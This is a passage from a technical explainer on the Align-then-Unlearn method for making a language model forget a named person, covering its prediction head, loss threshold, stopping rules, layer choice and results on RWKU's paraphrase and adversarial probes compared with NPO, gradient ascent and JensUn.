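The language model and the encoder stay fixed while the head trains. If training also changed the encoder, this loss alone would allow a useless solution in which the encoder and the head give every text the same vector. Spohn and colleagues suggest training the two jointly as future work, which would need some protection against this. Because the language model is fixed, the head learns to read its hidden states as they are. *L-MTP* (2025), which adds heads that predict individual later tokens, also freezes the original model while the new heads warm up, but then trains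 everything together. Align-then-Unlearn instead freezes the head and trains the language model, returning to train the head from time to time because the hidden states have changed.

### The reported set-up

The experiments used the language model Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, which has 32 layers and a context of about 4,000 tokens. Spohn and colleagues tried the method at layers 10, 20 and 30. The encoder computes a vector for every token and averages these vectors into one, according to Replicate's *all-mpnet-base-v2*. The encoder's developers had fine-tuned it on a billion pairs of sentences to recognize which sentences belonged together.

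The head has 6 layers with a hidden dimension of 768. Spohn and colleagues don't say what kind of layers these are, but their formula suggests transformer layers, which can combine information from different positions, because the head's input includes all the hidden states up to position $t$. Six standard transformer layers of that width, plus a matrix to reduce 3,072 numbers to 768, would have about 45 million parameters, a little over 1% of the language model. Six plain feed-forward layers would have about 5 million.

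Similar heads in other work are shallower. Some recent methods train a language model from the start to predict representations of future text as well as the next token, and *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) says they substantially increase how much a model learns from each token. One of these methods, future summary prediction, uses a head with a single transformer block to predict a compact representation of the whole continuation. *LightMTP* (2026) uses a two-layer feed-forward head, which has 4.7 million parameters in a 24-layer model.

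The paper on Align-then-Unlearn leaves out several settings that someone would need to repeat the experiment:

- the window length $k$ (the 3 in the "Water" example is only an illustration)
- the texts used for alignment
- the learning rates and the number of training steps
- how well the head predicted text it had not seen

Spohn and colleagues have published their code, so that is the place to look for the first three.

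The choice of alignment texts probably matters a lot. *L-MTP* trains its new heads on answers generated by the language model, so that they match the model's own predictions, and *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025) does the same. This seems sensible for unlearning too, which is concerned with the model's own output. But a general sample of that output may hardly mention King, and a head trained on so few mentions of him may never predict anything near his name. A head trained only on texts about King might predict him everywhere. A mixture of general text, passages about King and passages about similar writers should avoid both problems, though no experiment with Align-then-Unlearn has tested this.

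### How far ahead to predict

With $k=1$, the encoder receives a single token, such as "1947", "A" or a fragment of a word. The method would then be close to token-level unlearning again, and the encoder would be getting the wrong kind of input, since Hugging Face's *all mpnet base v2* recommends it for sentences and short paragraphs. The page also gives an upper limit on $k$, because the encoder by default ignores text after the first 384 word pieces.

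Long windows cause problems well before that limit. Later tokens are harder to predict, and the concept-aware method gives less weight to heads that predict further ahead. Align-then-Unlearn can't do this because it uses one vector for the whole window. And when the encoder averages over a hundred tokens, a three-token birthplace can't affect the result much.

The best evidence on what a head can recover from longer stretches of text comes from *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025), which did not involve unlearning. The researchers took hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B, a model about the size of Phi-3-mini, at the break between two paragraphs. Using up to a million texts that the model had written, they trained a linear map from these states to the next paragraph's vector in SONAR, a text encoder. SONAR has a decoder that turns vectors back into text, so they could read the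 predictions and compare them with the real paragraphs.

The predictions got the subject roughly right. A language model judged 76% of them to be in a related field or closer, compared with 4% for text generated from a blank prompt. But only 3% shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 79% when Llama wrote the paragraph again with the full context. Encoding and decoding the real paragraph with SONAR gave a text with a similarity of 0.94 to the original, so SONAR wasn't the main cause of the lost detail. Predictions of an outline of the whole text were even worse on details.

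A head that predicts whole paragraphs would probably predict that the text is about to discuss a horror writer's childhood, but not that the town is Portland. Penalising such predictions would push the model away from a topic, with a greater risk of affecting its output about other horror writers. Windows that cross a paragraph break are even less useful. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues copied hidden states into a blank prompt and let the model continue. The output's average similarity to the next paragraph's topic was 0.12 for states taken before the break and 0.48 for states taken at the break.

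One argument for a longer window is that the penalty might catch a birthplace it would otherwise miss. In the text "Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. King's mother raised him", for example, a window of ten or so tokens after "born in" includes King's name again.

A window of about one sentence is probably a reasonable starting point, because it can hold a complete statement and suits the encoder. But Spohn and colleagues don't compare window lengths.

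### How strong the head should be

If the head is too weak, it predicts almost the same embedding for every text, roughly the average of all the reference embeddings. The prediction's similarity to "Stephen King" then hardly changes between a passage about King and one about tennis. The second stage will therefore penalise nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on the threshold.

A head that is too powerful can make its own inferences. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe may infer plans that aren't in the model, because some things tend to occur together in text. Take the prompt "The author of *The Shining* is". At an early layer, the hidden states clearly encode the prompt's words, even if the model has not yet recalled the author. A head with tens of millions of parameters could learn during alignment to associate *The Shining* with King and supply the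 name itself. The unlearning stage would then train the language model to make the title unreadable to the head, instead of training it not to recall the author. The model might lose information about the film and its cast, while later layers could still produce King's name.

The task may not need such a large head. Pochinkov and colleagues compared decoded paragraphs with the real ones, using the same encoder as Spohn and colleagues, and the linear map scored 0.51 while a nonlinear network scored 0.50. However, their maps predicted whole paragraphs from the states at a single position, and predicting fine details in a short window may need more computation.

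The choice of layer affects how much the head has to compute. In a 42-layer model, Pochinkov and colleagues found that layers 25 to 35 had the most influence on the content of the next paragraph, and they estimated that the most useful layers lie at 60% to 80% of a model's depth. In Phi-3-mini, those would be about layers 19 to 26. A head at layer 20 could then read much of the information it needs, while one at layer 10 would have to compute more of it. However, Spohn and colleagues found no layer that was consistently best for unlearning.

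### Checking the head before unlearning

Spohn and colleagues report no separate test of the head. Their model did forget much about its targets, which suggests that the head provided a usable signal, but a developer with a new model or encoder would want to know whether the head works before changing the language model. The checks below are based on reasoning, and no experiment has shown that a head that passes them leads to better unlearning.

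The simplest check is the average similarity between predicted and reference embeddings on text the head has not seen. This score is hard to interpret without a comparison. A useful lower bound is the score from always predicting the average reference embedding. The head must clearly beat this to show that it responds to the text. For an upper comparison, the developer can let the language model write the next $k$ tokens and encode those. In the *ParaScopes* experiment, regenerated paragraphs reached only 0.82, so the linear map's 0.51 is better than it looks. Pochinkov and colleagues also had the model complete the real paragraph from its first five tokens, which scored 0.44.

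A good average can hide a head that fails on the one concept that matters. The developer should therefore also compute the similarity between the predicted embeddings and the target embedding on several kinds of held-out text:

| Held-out text | What a useful head should show |
|---|---|
| Passages where King's name comes next | High similarity |
| Facts about King without his name, such as his birthplace | Similarity clearly above that of unrelated text |
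| Passages about Dean Koontz or the cast of *The Shining* | Lower similarity than the passages about King |
| Passages about tennis | Similarity near the lowest level |

Suppose the scores average 0.6 at the positions before King's name, 0.3 for Koontz and 0.05 for tennis. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.6 would spare most of the text about Koontz. If Koontz averages 0.55, no threshold will separate the two writers well, and the developer should try a narrower description of King or a different window before going on. If the score in the second row is low, the penalty will probably miss those facts.

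The developer can check whether the head is doing its own inference by training an identical head on the vectors that enter the language model's first layer. If this second head predicts King after "The author of *The Shining* is" almost as well as the first, the knowledge is probably in the head. A smaller head or a later layer would then be a better choice.

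## Moving the model away from the target embedding

The "unlearn" stage keeps the prediction head fixed and trains the language model until the head's predictions are no longer close to the target embedding. Spohn and colleagues alternate this stage with realignment, in which they retrain the head, because a model can move a fixed head's predictions away from the target without forgetting much.

### The unlearning loss

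At a single position $t$, the loss introduced earlier is

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(\hat e_t,e_{\text{target}})-\tau\big).$$

The predicted embedding depends on the hidden states, which depend on the language model's parameters, so the gradient passes back through the fixed head into the language model. If the head takes its input from layer 20 of 32, the gradient reaches only the first 20 layers.

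Take a target embedding of (1, 0), a predicted embedding of (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of $\tau=0.5$. The similarity is 0.8, so the loss is 0.30. Suppose for now that training could move the prediction directly. For a prediction $p$ with similarity $s$ to a target $e$ of length 1, the gradient of the similarity is

$$\nabla_p s=\frac{1}{\lVert p\rVert}\left(e-s\,\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}\right).$$

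Here that equals (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). A step of size 0.5 in the opposite direction moves the prediction to (0.62, 0.84). Its similarity to the target is now about 0.59, so the loss is 0.09. The next step moves it to about (0.31, 1.07), where the similarity is 0.28. The loss and its gradient are then zero, so further steps change nothing.

Real training changes the weights, which produce the hidden states for every text. A step that lowers the similarity at one position may do little at another position about King, and may also alter a prediction about tennis. The loss on the tennis text was zero before the step and probably stays zero, so the loss doesn't penalize the change.

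Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) use a similar clamp at zero for token-level unlearning in *BLADE*. They train a model to be uncertain about each token of a forget text, using the loss $\max(0,\ \tau\log V-H)$. Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $\tau$ sets the required entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible. Once the model is uncertain enough about a token, the gradient for that token is exactly zero. They argue that this prevents two common failures: gradients that grow without limit and continued pressure on tokens the model has already forgotten. The same reasoning applies to Align-then-Unlearn, whose loss at any position lies between 0 and $1-\tau$.

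Above the threshold, though, the pressure doesn't fade as it does in NPO, because the slope of the loss with respect to the similarity stays at 1 until the similarity falls to $\tau$, then drops to 0. The gradient with respect to the prediction has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}/\lVert p\rVert$. For a prediction of length 1, this is 0.6 at a similarity of 0.8 but only 0.14 at 0.99, so the positions where the head predicts King most strongly get the weakest push at first.

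### What protects everything else

Spohn and colleagues describe the retain losses that other methods use, but their own loss has no retain term. Realignment doesn't replace one, since it changes only the head. Preserving other knowledge therefore depends entirely on the threshold and early stopping.

In principle, a model could bring the loss to zero by producing the same hidden states for every text, provided the head turned them into a vector far from King's. The model would then be useless. The objective doesn't rule this out, though it is unlikely early in training because training starts from a working model and takes small steps. REPO, the method in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), guards against a similar collapse by penalising changes in the model's token probabilities on harmless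 text.

The loss also doesn't specify where the predictions should move. In the example, the prediction moved towards (0, 1). If the encoder's vector for Dean Koontz lies there, the model has learned to predict Koontz where it used to predict King, and the loss is still zero. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the retain texts to set the direction. It pulls the representation of a forget text towards that of a paraphrase and pushes it away from the representations of retain texts.

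Other methods with a threshold keep training on retain texts throughout. BLADE takes several steps on retain texts before each forgetting step, so that it can repair the damage from the previous one. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, start from the principle of "forget enough, but no more than necessary". They minimise the loss on the retain set subject to the condition that the loss on the forget set, $L_f$, is at least $\alpha$. After each step, they update the weight on forgetting:

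$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu(\alpha-L_f)\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a positive constant. The weight grows while the model remembers too much and shrinks once it has forgotten enough. When it reaches zero, only the retain training continues. If that training brings the knowledge back, the weight rises again. On TOFU, adding this control to existing methods left the models with higher utility after forgetting.

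These results support having an explicit definition of "enough". They don't show that a threshold can protect a model without retain training, as Align-then-Unlearn requires. A retain term doesn't guarantee protection either. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then had it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. With RMU, whose objective includes a retain term, accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. With PINT, it was 97%.

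### Why one round is not enough

A fixed head uses only some of the information in the hidden states. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state both indicate King, with values (0.9, 0.9), and the head learned to use only the first because that was enough. Unlearning can reduce the loss to zero by changing the hidden state to (0, 0.9). The head then no longer predicts King, but the later layers can still use the second coordinate to produce his name.

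Realignment exposes this. The head trains again on the changed hidden states and learns to use the second coordinate, so its similarity to the target rises and the next round of unlearning has something to remove. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
target ← Enc("Stephen King")
train the head with the language model fixed         # align
choose a starting value for τ

repeat:
    for several steps:                               # unlearn
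        compute the predicted embeddings for a batch of texts
        loss ← average of max(0, cos(prediction, target) − τ)
        update the language model; keep the head fixed

    for several steps:                               # realign
        compute the predicted and reference embeddings
        loss ← average of 1 − cos(prediction, reference)
        update the head; keep the language model fixed

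    test the model on forget questions and retain questions
    save a checkpoint
    lower τ if necessary
until the model has forgotten enough or lost too much
```

The test on retain questions is a sensible addition to the published method, given that the loss has no retain term.

Spohn and colleagues argue that removal is robust only if even an optimally retrained head can't predict the concept from the hidden states, because they no longer contain the information it would need. But they concede that running the alternation to full convergence would also destroy useful knowledge. For example, after the words "Stephen King's latest novel", a good head can predict that the text will go on about King because his name is in the prompt. To prevent that prediction, the model would have to lose the ability to read his name. The method therefore has to stop before it meets the standard for robust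 removal.

Realignment needs a mixture of texts, as the first alignment did. If nearly all of them are about King, the head can predict his embedding without using the hidden states, by always giving the average reference embedding. Suppose some reference embeddings equal King's vector and the rest equal a vector at right angles to it. The average's similarity to King's vector then exceeds 0.5 once more than about 37% of the embeddings equal his vector. With $\tau=0.5$, the loss would then stay positive even if the model's hidden states contained no information about King, and training would keep damaging the model. To avoid this, the developer can compute the average reference embedding of the realignment texts and keep $\tau$ above that average's similarity to the target embedding.

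REPO doesn't need separate rounds. It attaches a small network, the discriminator, to the hidden states and trains it to tell toxic continuations from harmless ones. During the same backward pass, a component between the discriminator and the language model reverses the sign of the gradient, so each step improves the discriminator while changing the language model to make the two kinds of continuation harder to tell apart. Align-then-Unlearn couldn't directly reverse the gradient of its alignment loss, because that would make all upcoming text harder to predict, including text about tennis. It would need a loss specific to King, such as one for a classifier that separates passages about him from other passages.

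PINT avoids training an opponent at all. Its measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), is zero only when the hidden states carry no information about the next token. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

$$\text{EM}-\text{EM}_\perp\le C\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(Z,X)},$$

where $Z$ is the final hidden state and $X$ the next token. EM is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ is the share it would get right by guessing, about 0.01 on TOFU. The factor $C$ depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change with the hidden state. If the dependence is zero, no head of any size can do better than guessing. PINT can aim for this without making the model unable to read King's name, because the condition applies only to chosen tokens, such as those in the answers. But the developer then has to supply those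 answers, which a named target was meant to avoid.

Even if the retrained head fails to recover the concept, the model may still depend on it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows theoretically that an adversarial classifier can be equally accurate on a representation that still uses an unwanted feature and on one that doesn't.

### Choosing the threshold

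Spohn and colleagues lower $\tau$ gradually during training. A high starting value limits the penalty to the positions where the model most clearly predicts the target, and each reduction extends it to weaker predictions. With the average similarities supposed earlier (0.6 before King's name, 0.3 for Koontz and 0.05 for tennis), a threshold of 0.5 applies the penalty mostly to King. At 0.25, it also applies to much of the text about Koontz, and at zero, some of the text about tennis also receives a small penalty. Lowering $\tau$ in stages lets the developer check how much harm each reduction does and return to an earlier checkpoint if it does too much.

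Spohn and colleagues also found that a value tuned on one target worked less well on others. This is to be expected, because a writer with many close contemporaries has more neighbours near the target embedding than a person with an unusual career. The same threshold can therefore penalise the writer's neighbours but not the other person's. The head may also have been trained on far more examples of one person than another, which would make its predictions for that person stronger.

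Changing the encoder makes the problem worse. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared encoders on the same pairs of sentences and found that a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. A published value of $\tau$ is therefore little use with a different encoder. Differences between encoders can't explain the differences between targets in the Align-then-Unlearn experiments, which all used one encoder. A closer parallel is earlier work, cited in the 2026 paper, on reusing stored answers when a new question resembles an old one. No single threshold guaranteed a correct answer, and the researchers learned a separate one for each stored entry.

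For unlearning, a developer could set $\tau$ from the measurements on held-out text, starting halfway between the averages for King and Koontz. The developer would have to repeat the measurements after each realignment, because the new head may produce higher or lower similarities than the old one. No experiment has tested this rule. It would also make naming a target less convenient, since every new name would need its own comparison texts and threshold.

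### Deciding when to stop

The unlearning loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. It can reach zero because the fixed head no longer detects knowledge that the model still has, and it can stay above zero long after the model has stopped answering questions about the target. Spohn and colleagues instead use forget accuracy, the model's accuracy on questions about the target, and take checkpoints when it falls to 50%, 35% and 20%.

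Three checkpoints are more informative than one because the better method can depend on how much the model has forgotten. Suppose that method A leaves general accuracy at 68% when forget accuracy reaches 35%, and at 58% when it reaches 20%. Method B leaves general accuracy at 65% and 63% at the same two points, so A is better at the first checkpoint but worse at the second. For this reason, Shkabrii and colleagues compared methods over the whole range of forgetting, which took about 2,400 training configurations and 2,000 hours on H100 processors. A developer with a single request can also use the checkpoints to choose how much general accuracy to give up for more forgetting. A company that must remove a home address would presumably accept a larger loss than one that wants its model to say less about a celebrity.

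The name defines what the loss penalises, but the stopping rule also requires someone to write forget questions, which determine how long the penalty lasts. If the same questions later serve as the test, the forget accuracy is partly a result of the choice of checkpoint. The developer should keep a separate set for the final test, with different facts and wording.

Forget accuracy can also fall while the model keeps the information. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models of up to 210 million parameters, then applied a token-level unlearning method to questions and answers about people. The larger models appeared to forget the answers, but tests on the people's biographies showed that they had kept much of the information. Align-then-Unlearn uses a different loss, so it may not have this weakness, but it would still be prudent to include fill-in-the-blank and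 biography-completion prompts alongside direct questions in the stopping questions.

Unlearning can also go too far. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) found that the loss on the forget set kept rising during unlearning and eventually passed that of a model retrained without the data. After that point, training distorted the model's answers more than forgetting required. For a real person like King, nobody has a retrained model to compare with. But a model that had never read about him would still guess some answers correctly, such as his nationality, so a forget accuracy of zero isn't the natural goal.

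Other methods decide automatically when to stop. BLADE ends training when a moving average of the change in its forget loss drops below a fraction of its peak. This rule wouldn't suit Align-then-Unlearn within a single round, since the loss may level off only because the fixed head has stopped working. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) tests the model itself after each round, for example on how much of the forget text it can still reproduce. If the result is below a set level, training stops. Otherwise, the method adds one more layer to those it may change and runs another round. Testing between rounds fits Align-then-Unlearn's alternation well, as long as the developer also limits how much retained accuracy may fall.

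### Choosing the layer

Spohn and colleagues tried placing the head at layers 10, 20 and 30 of 32, and none was consistently best when averaged across targets. But the layer could matter a great deal for a single target. For Warren Buffett, forget accuracy was 54.32% with the head at layer 10 and 12.40% at layer 20. Lower forget accuracy means stronger forgetting, but layer 20 isn't necessarily the better choice, because stronger forgetting often damages more of the model's other knowledge.

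A later paper, *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the best layer varies. The researchers trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's fictitious authors and another only on the authors to be retained. On its own, the second model correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the omitted authors. When the researchers copied a single hidden state from the first model into the same layer of the second and let the second finish the computation, it predicted every token correctly. The hidden state must already have contained the answer, and the remaining layers needed only general skill to turn it into a token. The layer at which this first worked reliably differed widely from one input to another.

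Kim and colleagues therefore choose a layer for each token of each answer. They multiply the hidden state at every layer by the model's output matrix and find the earliest layer from which the correct token always ranks first. Training then makes the hidden state at that layer orthogonal to the token's output vector. Intervening a few layers earlier weakened forgetting, probably because later layers could still recover the answer. Intervening later disturbed layers that the model uses to produce text in general. No fixed layer did as well as choosing one per input. Using the chosen layers with four existing losses, including those of NPO and RMU, improved forgetting in every case.

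If many facts about Buffett form after layer 10 of Phi-3-mini, a head at layer 10 acts too early, and the later layers can still supply the answers. This explanation is plausible and fits the numbers, but one target is not enough to confirm it. The head at layer 10 may instead have learned to predict Buffett less well.

Kim and colleagues also offer some support for another explanation. They tried two alternatives to the output matrix that need their own training, and both were worse at locating the layer where an answer forms. They conjecture that the training lets these tools predict the answer before the model has finished computing it. A six-layer head has much more capacity to do this, so at layer 10 it may have inferred Buffett from the prompt.

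The evidence doesn't favor one depth for every method. The best fixed layer for Kim and colleagues' loss was close to the end of the model, while KUDA worked best when it changed layers 6 to 9. Fang and colleagues also found that changing the first few layers removed little knowledge and badly damaged utility, perhaps because those layers handle basic features that all tasks share. However, these experiments measure different things, because developers using KUDA choose which layers to change, whereas those using Align-then-Unlearn choose where to read the hidden states, and the gradient reaches every earlier layer.

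Choosing a layer for each input would be harder with Align-then-Unlearn, because Kim and colleagues' procedure requires the right answer token and a concept such as "Stephen King" has no single correct token. The developer could train heads at several layers and penalise all their predictions, but this would take more computation and probably cause more damage. Trying two or three layers for each target and comparing the checkpoints at equal forget accuracy would take less computation.

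### Signs of a bad run

The loss normally rises somewhat after realignment because the new head detects information that the old one missed, but these rises should get smaller over several rounds. A steady increase in the loss on unrelated text is more worrying. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* reports this increase, together with falling embedding similarity, as evidence that unlearning has spread beyond its target. The other diagnoses below follow mostly from how the method works and have not yet been tested in experiments with Align-then-Unlearn.

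| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss reaches zero, but forget accuracy hardly changes | The head misses the knowledge, or the facts score below $\tau$ | Realign the head, then try a lower $\tau$ or another layer |
| The loss returns to its old level after every realignment | The hidden states still contain the information, or the head infers it from the prompt | Compare with a head that reads only the model's input vectors |
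| The loss stays above zero while the model's writing gets worse | $\tau$ is too low for the mixture of texts | Raise $\tau$ or add unrelated texts |
| Similarity drops far below $\tau$ within a few steps | The steps are too large | Return to a checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
| Accuracy on Koontz falls along with accuracy on King | The target embedding is too broad, or $\tau$ is too low | Use a narrower description or a higher $\tau$ |
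| Loss on unrelated text rises steadily | Changes to shared weights are damaging general ability | Stop earlier or add a retain loss |
| Direct questions fail, but the model can still complete King's biography | The model has stopped answering one kind of prompt | Add other formats to the training texts and the stopping questions |

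## Checking whether forgetting survives rephrasing

Forgetting can fail when the model rewords its old answer or when a user rewords the question. A target embedding should help with reworded answers, but it is much less clear whether it helps with reworded questions.

### How suppressing an answer promotes its paraphrases

The earlier example of the squeezing effect assumed that the remaining answers keep their proportions when training suppresses one of them. Under gradient ascent, the likeliest alternatives gain more than that. Suppose the model chooses among complete responses, and gives response $v$ a probability $\pi_v$ proportional to $e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is its score. One step of gradient ascent against response $y$, with step size $\eta$, changes the scores by

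$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,(\pi_v-\mathbf{1}[v=y]).$$

Every alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability. For the same three responses as before, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and $\eta=1$, the scores change by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, and the new probabilities are about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Relative to its old value, the probability of the close paraphrase rises by 40%, and that of everything else by 27%. Li and colleagues derive the same term for the tokens of a real model, where each update also affects other texts that the model treats as similar.

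Li and colleagues tested the idea on TOFU's fictitious authors with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, they had the model generate many answers to each forget question, sorted these by probability, and used a second language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable 20% were the closest. After unlearning with NPO, the model's new answers were only slightly less similar to the original than that top group, and much more similar than the answers of a model retrained without the data. During unlearning, as the original answer became less likely, the top group at first became more likely under both gradient ascent and NPO. The paraphrases stayed likely under NPO, but gradient ascent eventually broke the model and made all the answers less likely.

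The usual automatic scores don't detect when a model gives the same information in different words. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. When the model changed its sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's books to "She mainly writes in English", its ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20, although the answer still gave the language.

Kim and colleagues show a similar case with a larger Llama model. The original answer to a question about a geology author from Karachi was "The author's full name is Hina Ameen." After NPO, the model began by restating the question, then gave the name as "HinaAmeen". They attribute this to NPO suppressing the tokens of the original answer in their original order, so a different opening can still lead to the name.

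Li and colleagues' remedy, which also suppresses the model's own most confident answers, reduces the problem. In a test of unlearning 5% of TOFU's authors from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the better of the remedy's two versions scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model.

Align-then-Unlearn shouldn't need this remedy when the answer is the target's name. After "The author of *The Shining* is", the continuations "Stephen King" and "King, the horror novelist" have similar embeddings, so the model can't lower its loss much by switching between them. This advantage of a semantic target applies only to answers that resemble the target.

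### What RWKU asks

Jin and colleagues chose RWKU's 200 famous people by their Wikipedia page views. The benchmark, which Spohn and colleagues used, tests forgetting with 13,131 probes of three kinds:

- 3,268 fill-in-the-blank probes, which are sentences from the person's Wikipedia page with a fact removed
- 2,879 question-answer probes, which ask about such facts in restructured form
- 6,984 adversarial probes, which try to get past the unlearning

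GPT-4 wrote the probes from Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues kept those that Llama 3 8B could answer and checked them by hand. Because the probes were selected using Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-mini gets fewer than half of the plain questions right even before unlearning.

The adversarial probes come in nine types, and only some of them reword the question. A reverse query describes the person and asks for the name. Other probes replace names with synonyms or aliases, or ask in French, German or Spanish. Three types add a command before the question, add an encouraging phrase after it, or give the model a role such as historian. The rest provide background about the person, an example question with its answer, or a set of options to choose from. In tests on Llama 3, the most effective probes were the added commands, encouraging phrases, multiple-choice questions and reverse queries.

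RWKU scores all three kinds of probe with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. Lower scores mean stronger forgetting.

### How Align-then-Unlearn scored

The table gives the scores of Phi-3-mini before unlearning, at the three checkpoints of Align-then-Unlearn, and after two token-level methods that update all the model's parameters.

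| | Fill-in-the-blank | Question-answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 47.1 | 47.4 | 55.8 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 50% checkpoint | 36.3 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 35% checkpoint | 24.1 | 24.8 | 37.2 |
| Align-then-Unlearn, 20% checkpoint | 13.5 | 15.3 | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 17.8 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
| NPO | 22.5 | 16.9 | 27.3 |

Spohn and colleagues call 13.5 the question-answer score in their text, but their table puts it under fill-in-the-blank. The table is probably right, since its columns for the other methods match those in the benchmark paper.

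At the strictest checkpoint, Align-then-Unlearn's adversarial score is about the same as those of gradient ascent and NPO. This is partly because the stopping rule's 20% limit happens to be close to gradient ascent's average of 19.5 over the three kinds of probe. With a stricter rule, Align-then-Unlearn would have scored lower on everything, but the model would also have lost some other knowledge.

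A better indication of robustness is how much more the adversarial probes recover than the plain questions do. The difference is 10.6 points for Align-then-Unlearn, 12.0 for gradient ascent and 10.4 for NPO. If the semantic target made forgetting more robust to rephrasing, this difference should be clearly smaller for Align-then-Unlearn, but it isn't. However, the adversarial score averages all nine types of probe, so an advantage on reverse queries alone could easily disappear. The score also includes multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess correctly even if it knows nothing about King.

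Align-then-Unlearn looks better on fill-in-the-blank probes, by 4.3 points over gradient ascent and 9.0 over NPO. But its scores are averages across 15 people, while the baseline scores come from the benchmark paper, where Jin and colleagues averaged across 100 people. If, for illustration, the standard deviation between people were 15 points, the 15-person average would have a standard error of about 4 points. The lead over gradient ascent could then be due to which people Spohn and colleagues picked.

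They ran no dedicated paraphrase test, which would ask about the same fact in several different wordings. In the body of the paper, they write only that working with conceptual similarity "could enable unlearning that is robust to rephrased prompts". Their impact statement is less careful and describes the method as "enhancing robustness to rephrasing". By February 2026, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues were citing the paper in the introduction to REPO as evidence that embedding-based unlearning has "been shown to be more resilient to paraphrasing attacks". The cited paper's experiments don't support that claim.

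### Counting the worst answer

RWKU's scoring probably also understates how much each model still knows. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to the same benchmark and Phi-3-mini model. They wrote nine paraphrases of each question and asked each one on its own and after three unrelated questions with their answers. A language model judged whether each response was correct, because ROUGE-L had agreed poorly with human judgments on 360 responses. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model answered every version of the question incorrectly.

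On the question-answer probes, this raised measured accuracy by 17% for the original model and by 6% to 28% for the unlearned ones. It also exposed more knowledge than RWKU's adversarial probes did. Asking a question in ten ordinary ways can therefore be a harder test than using adversarial prompts that are scored separately and averaged.

A small chance of a leak adds up quickly under this rule. If each wording independently has a probability $p$ of revealing a fact, then at least one of $n$ wordings reveals it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.1$ and $n=15$, that is 79%. Real paraphrases aren't independent, so the true probability would usually be lower, but a user can also keep trying new wordings, much as this test does. Lucky guesses add up in the same way, so Singh and colleagues built a dataset of 100 forget questions about little-known historical events, with specific dates,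 names and places as answers.

Their own method, JensUn, works at the output level. It trains the model to reply "No idea" to forget questions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions over next tokens:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For forget questions, $P$ is the model's distribution and $Q$ puts all its probability on the next token of the refusal. For retain questions, $Q$ is the original model's distribution, so the loss penalises any change.

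The choice of divergence mostly affects the start of training, when the model gives the refusal a very low probability $q$. The size of the gradient with respect to the model's scores is $2(1-q)$ for the plain KL divergence and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for JensUn. At $q=0.01$, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. The retain loss has no gradient at the start because the model hasn't changed yet, so a large forget gradient would damage the model before the retain loss could counteract the damage.

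In principle, JensUn also avoids the squeezing effect, in which probability taken from an answer shifts to its paraphrases. Gradient ascent and NPO allow this because they lower the answer's probability without specifying where it should go. JensUn assigns that probability to a refusal, which leaves little for paraphrases.

On the little-known events, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 76% of the facts correctly by the strict count before unlearning, 6% after NPO, 12% after RMU and none after JensUn. When Phi-3-mini had to forget ten of RWKU's people at once, its question-answer score was 78.6% before unlearning, 50.4% after NPO and 6.1% after JensUn. Phi-3-mini's 47.4 in the earlier table is an average of ROUGE-L scores for single answers. Align-then-Unlearn's 15.3 is the same kind of average, and its strict count would probably be higher.

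### Reverse and indirect questions

All these paraphrases still name the target and ask for a fact about it. Peleg and colleagues published a broader test, SUITE, in July 2026. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each, they extracted 25 facts and wrote three questions per fact. One of the Challenger facts is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff:

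- The direct question names the Challenger and asks how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart.
- The reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
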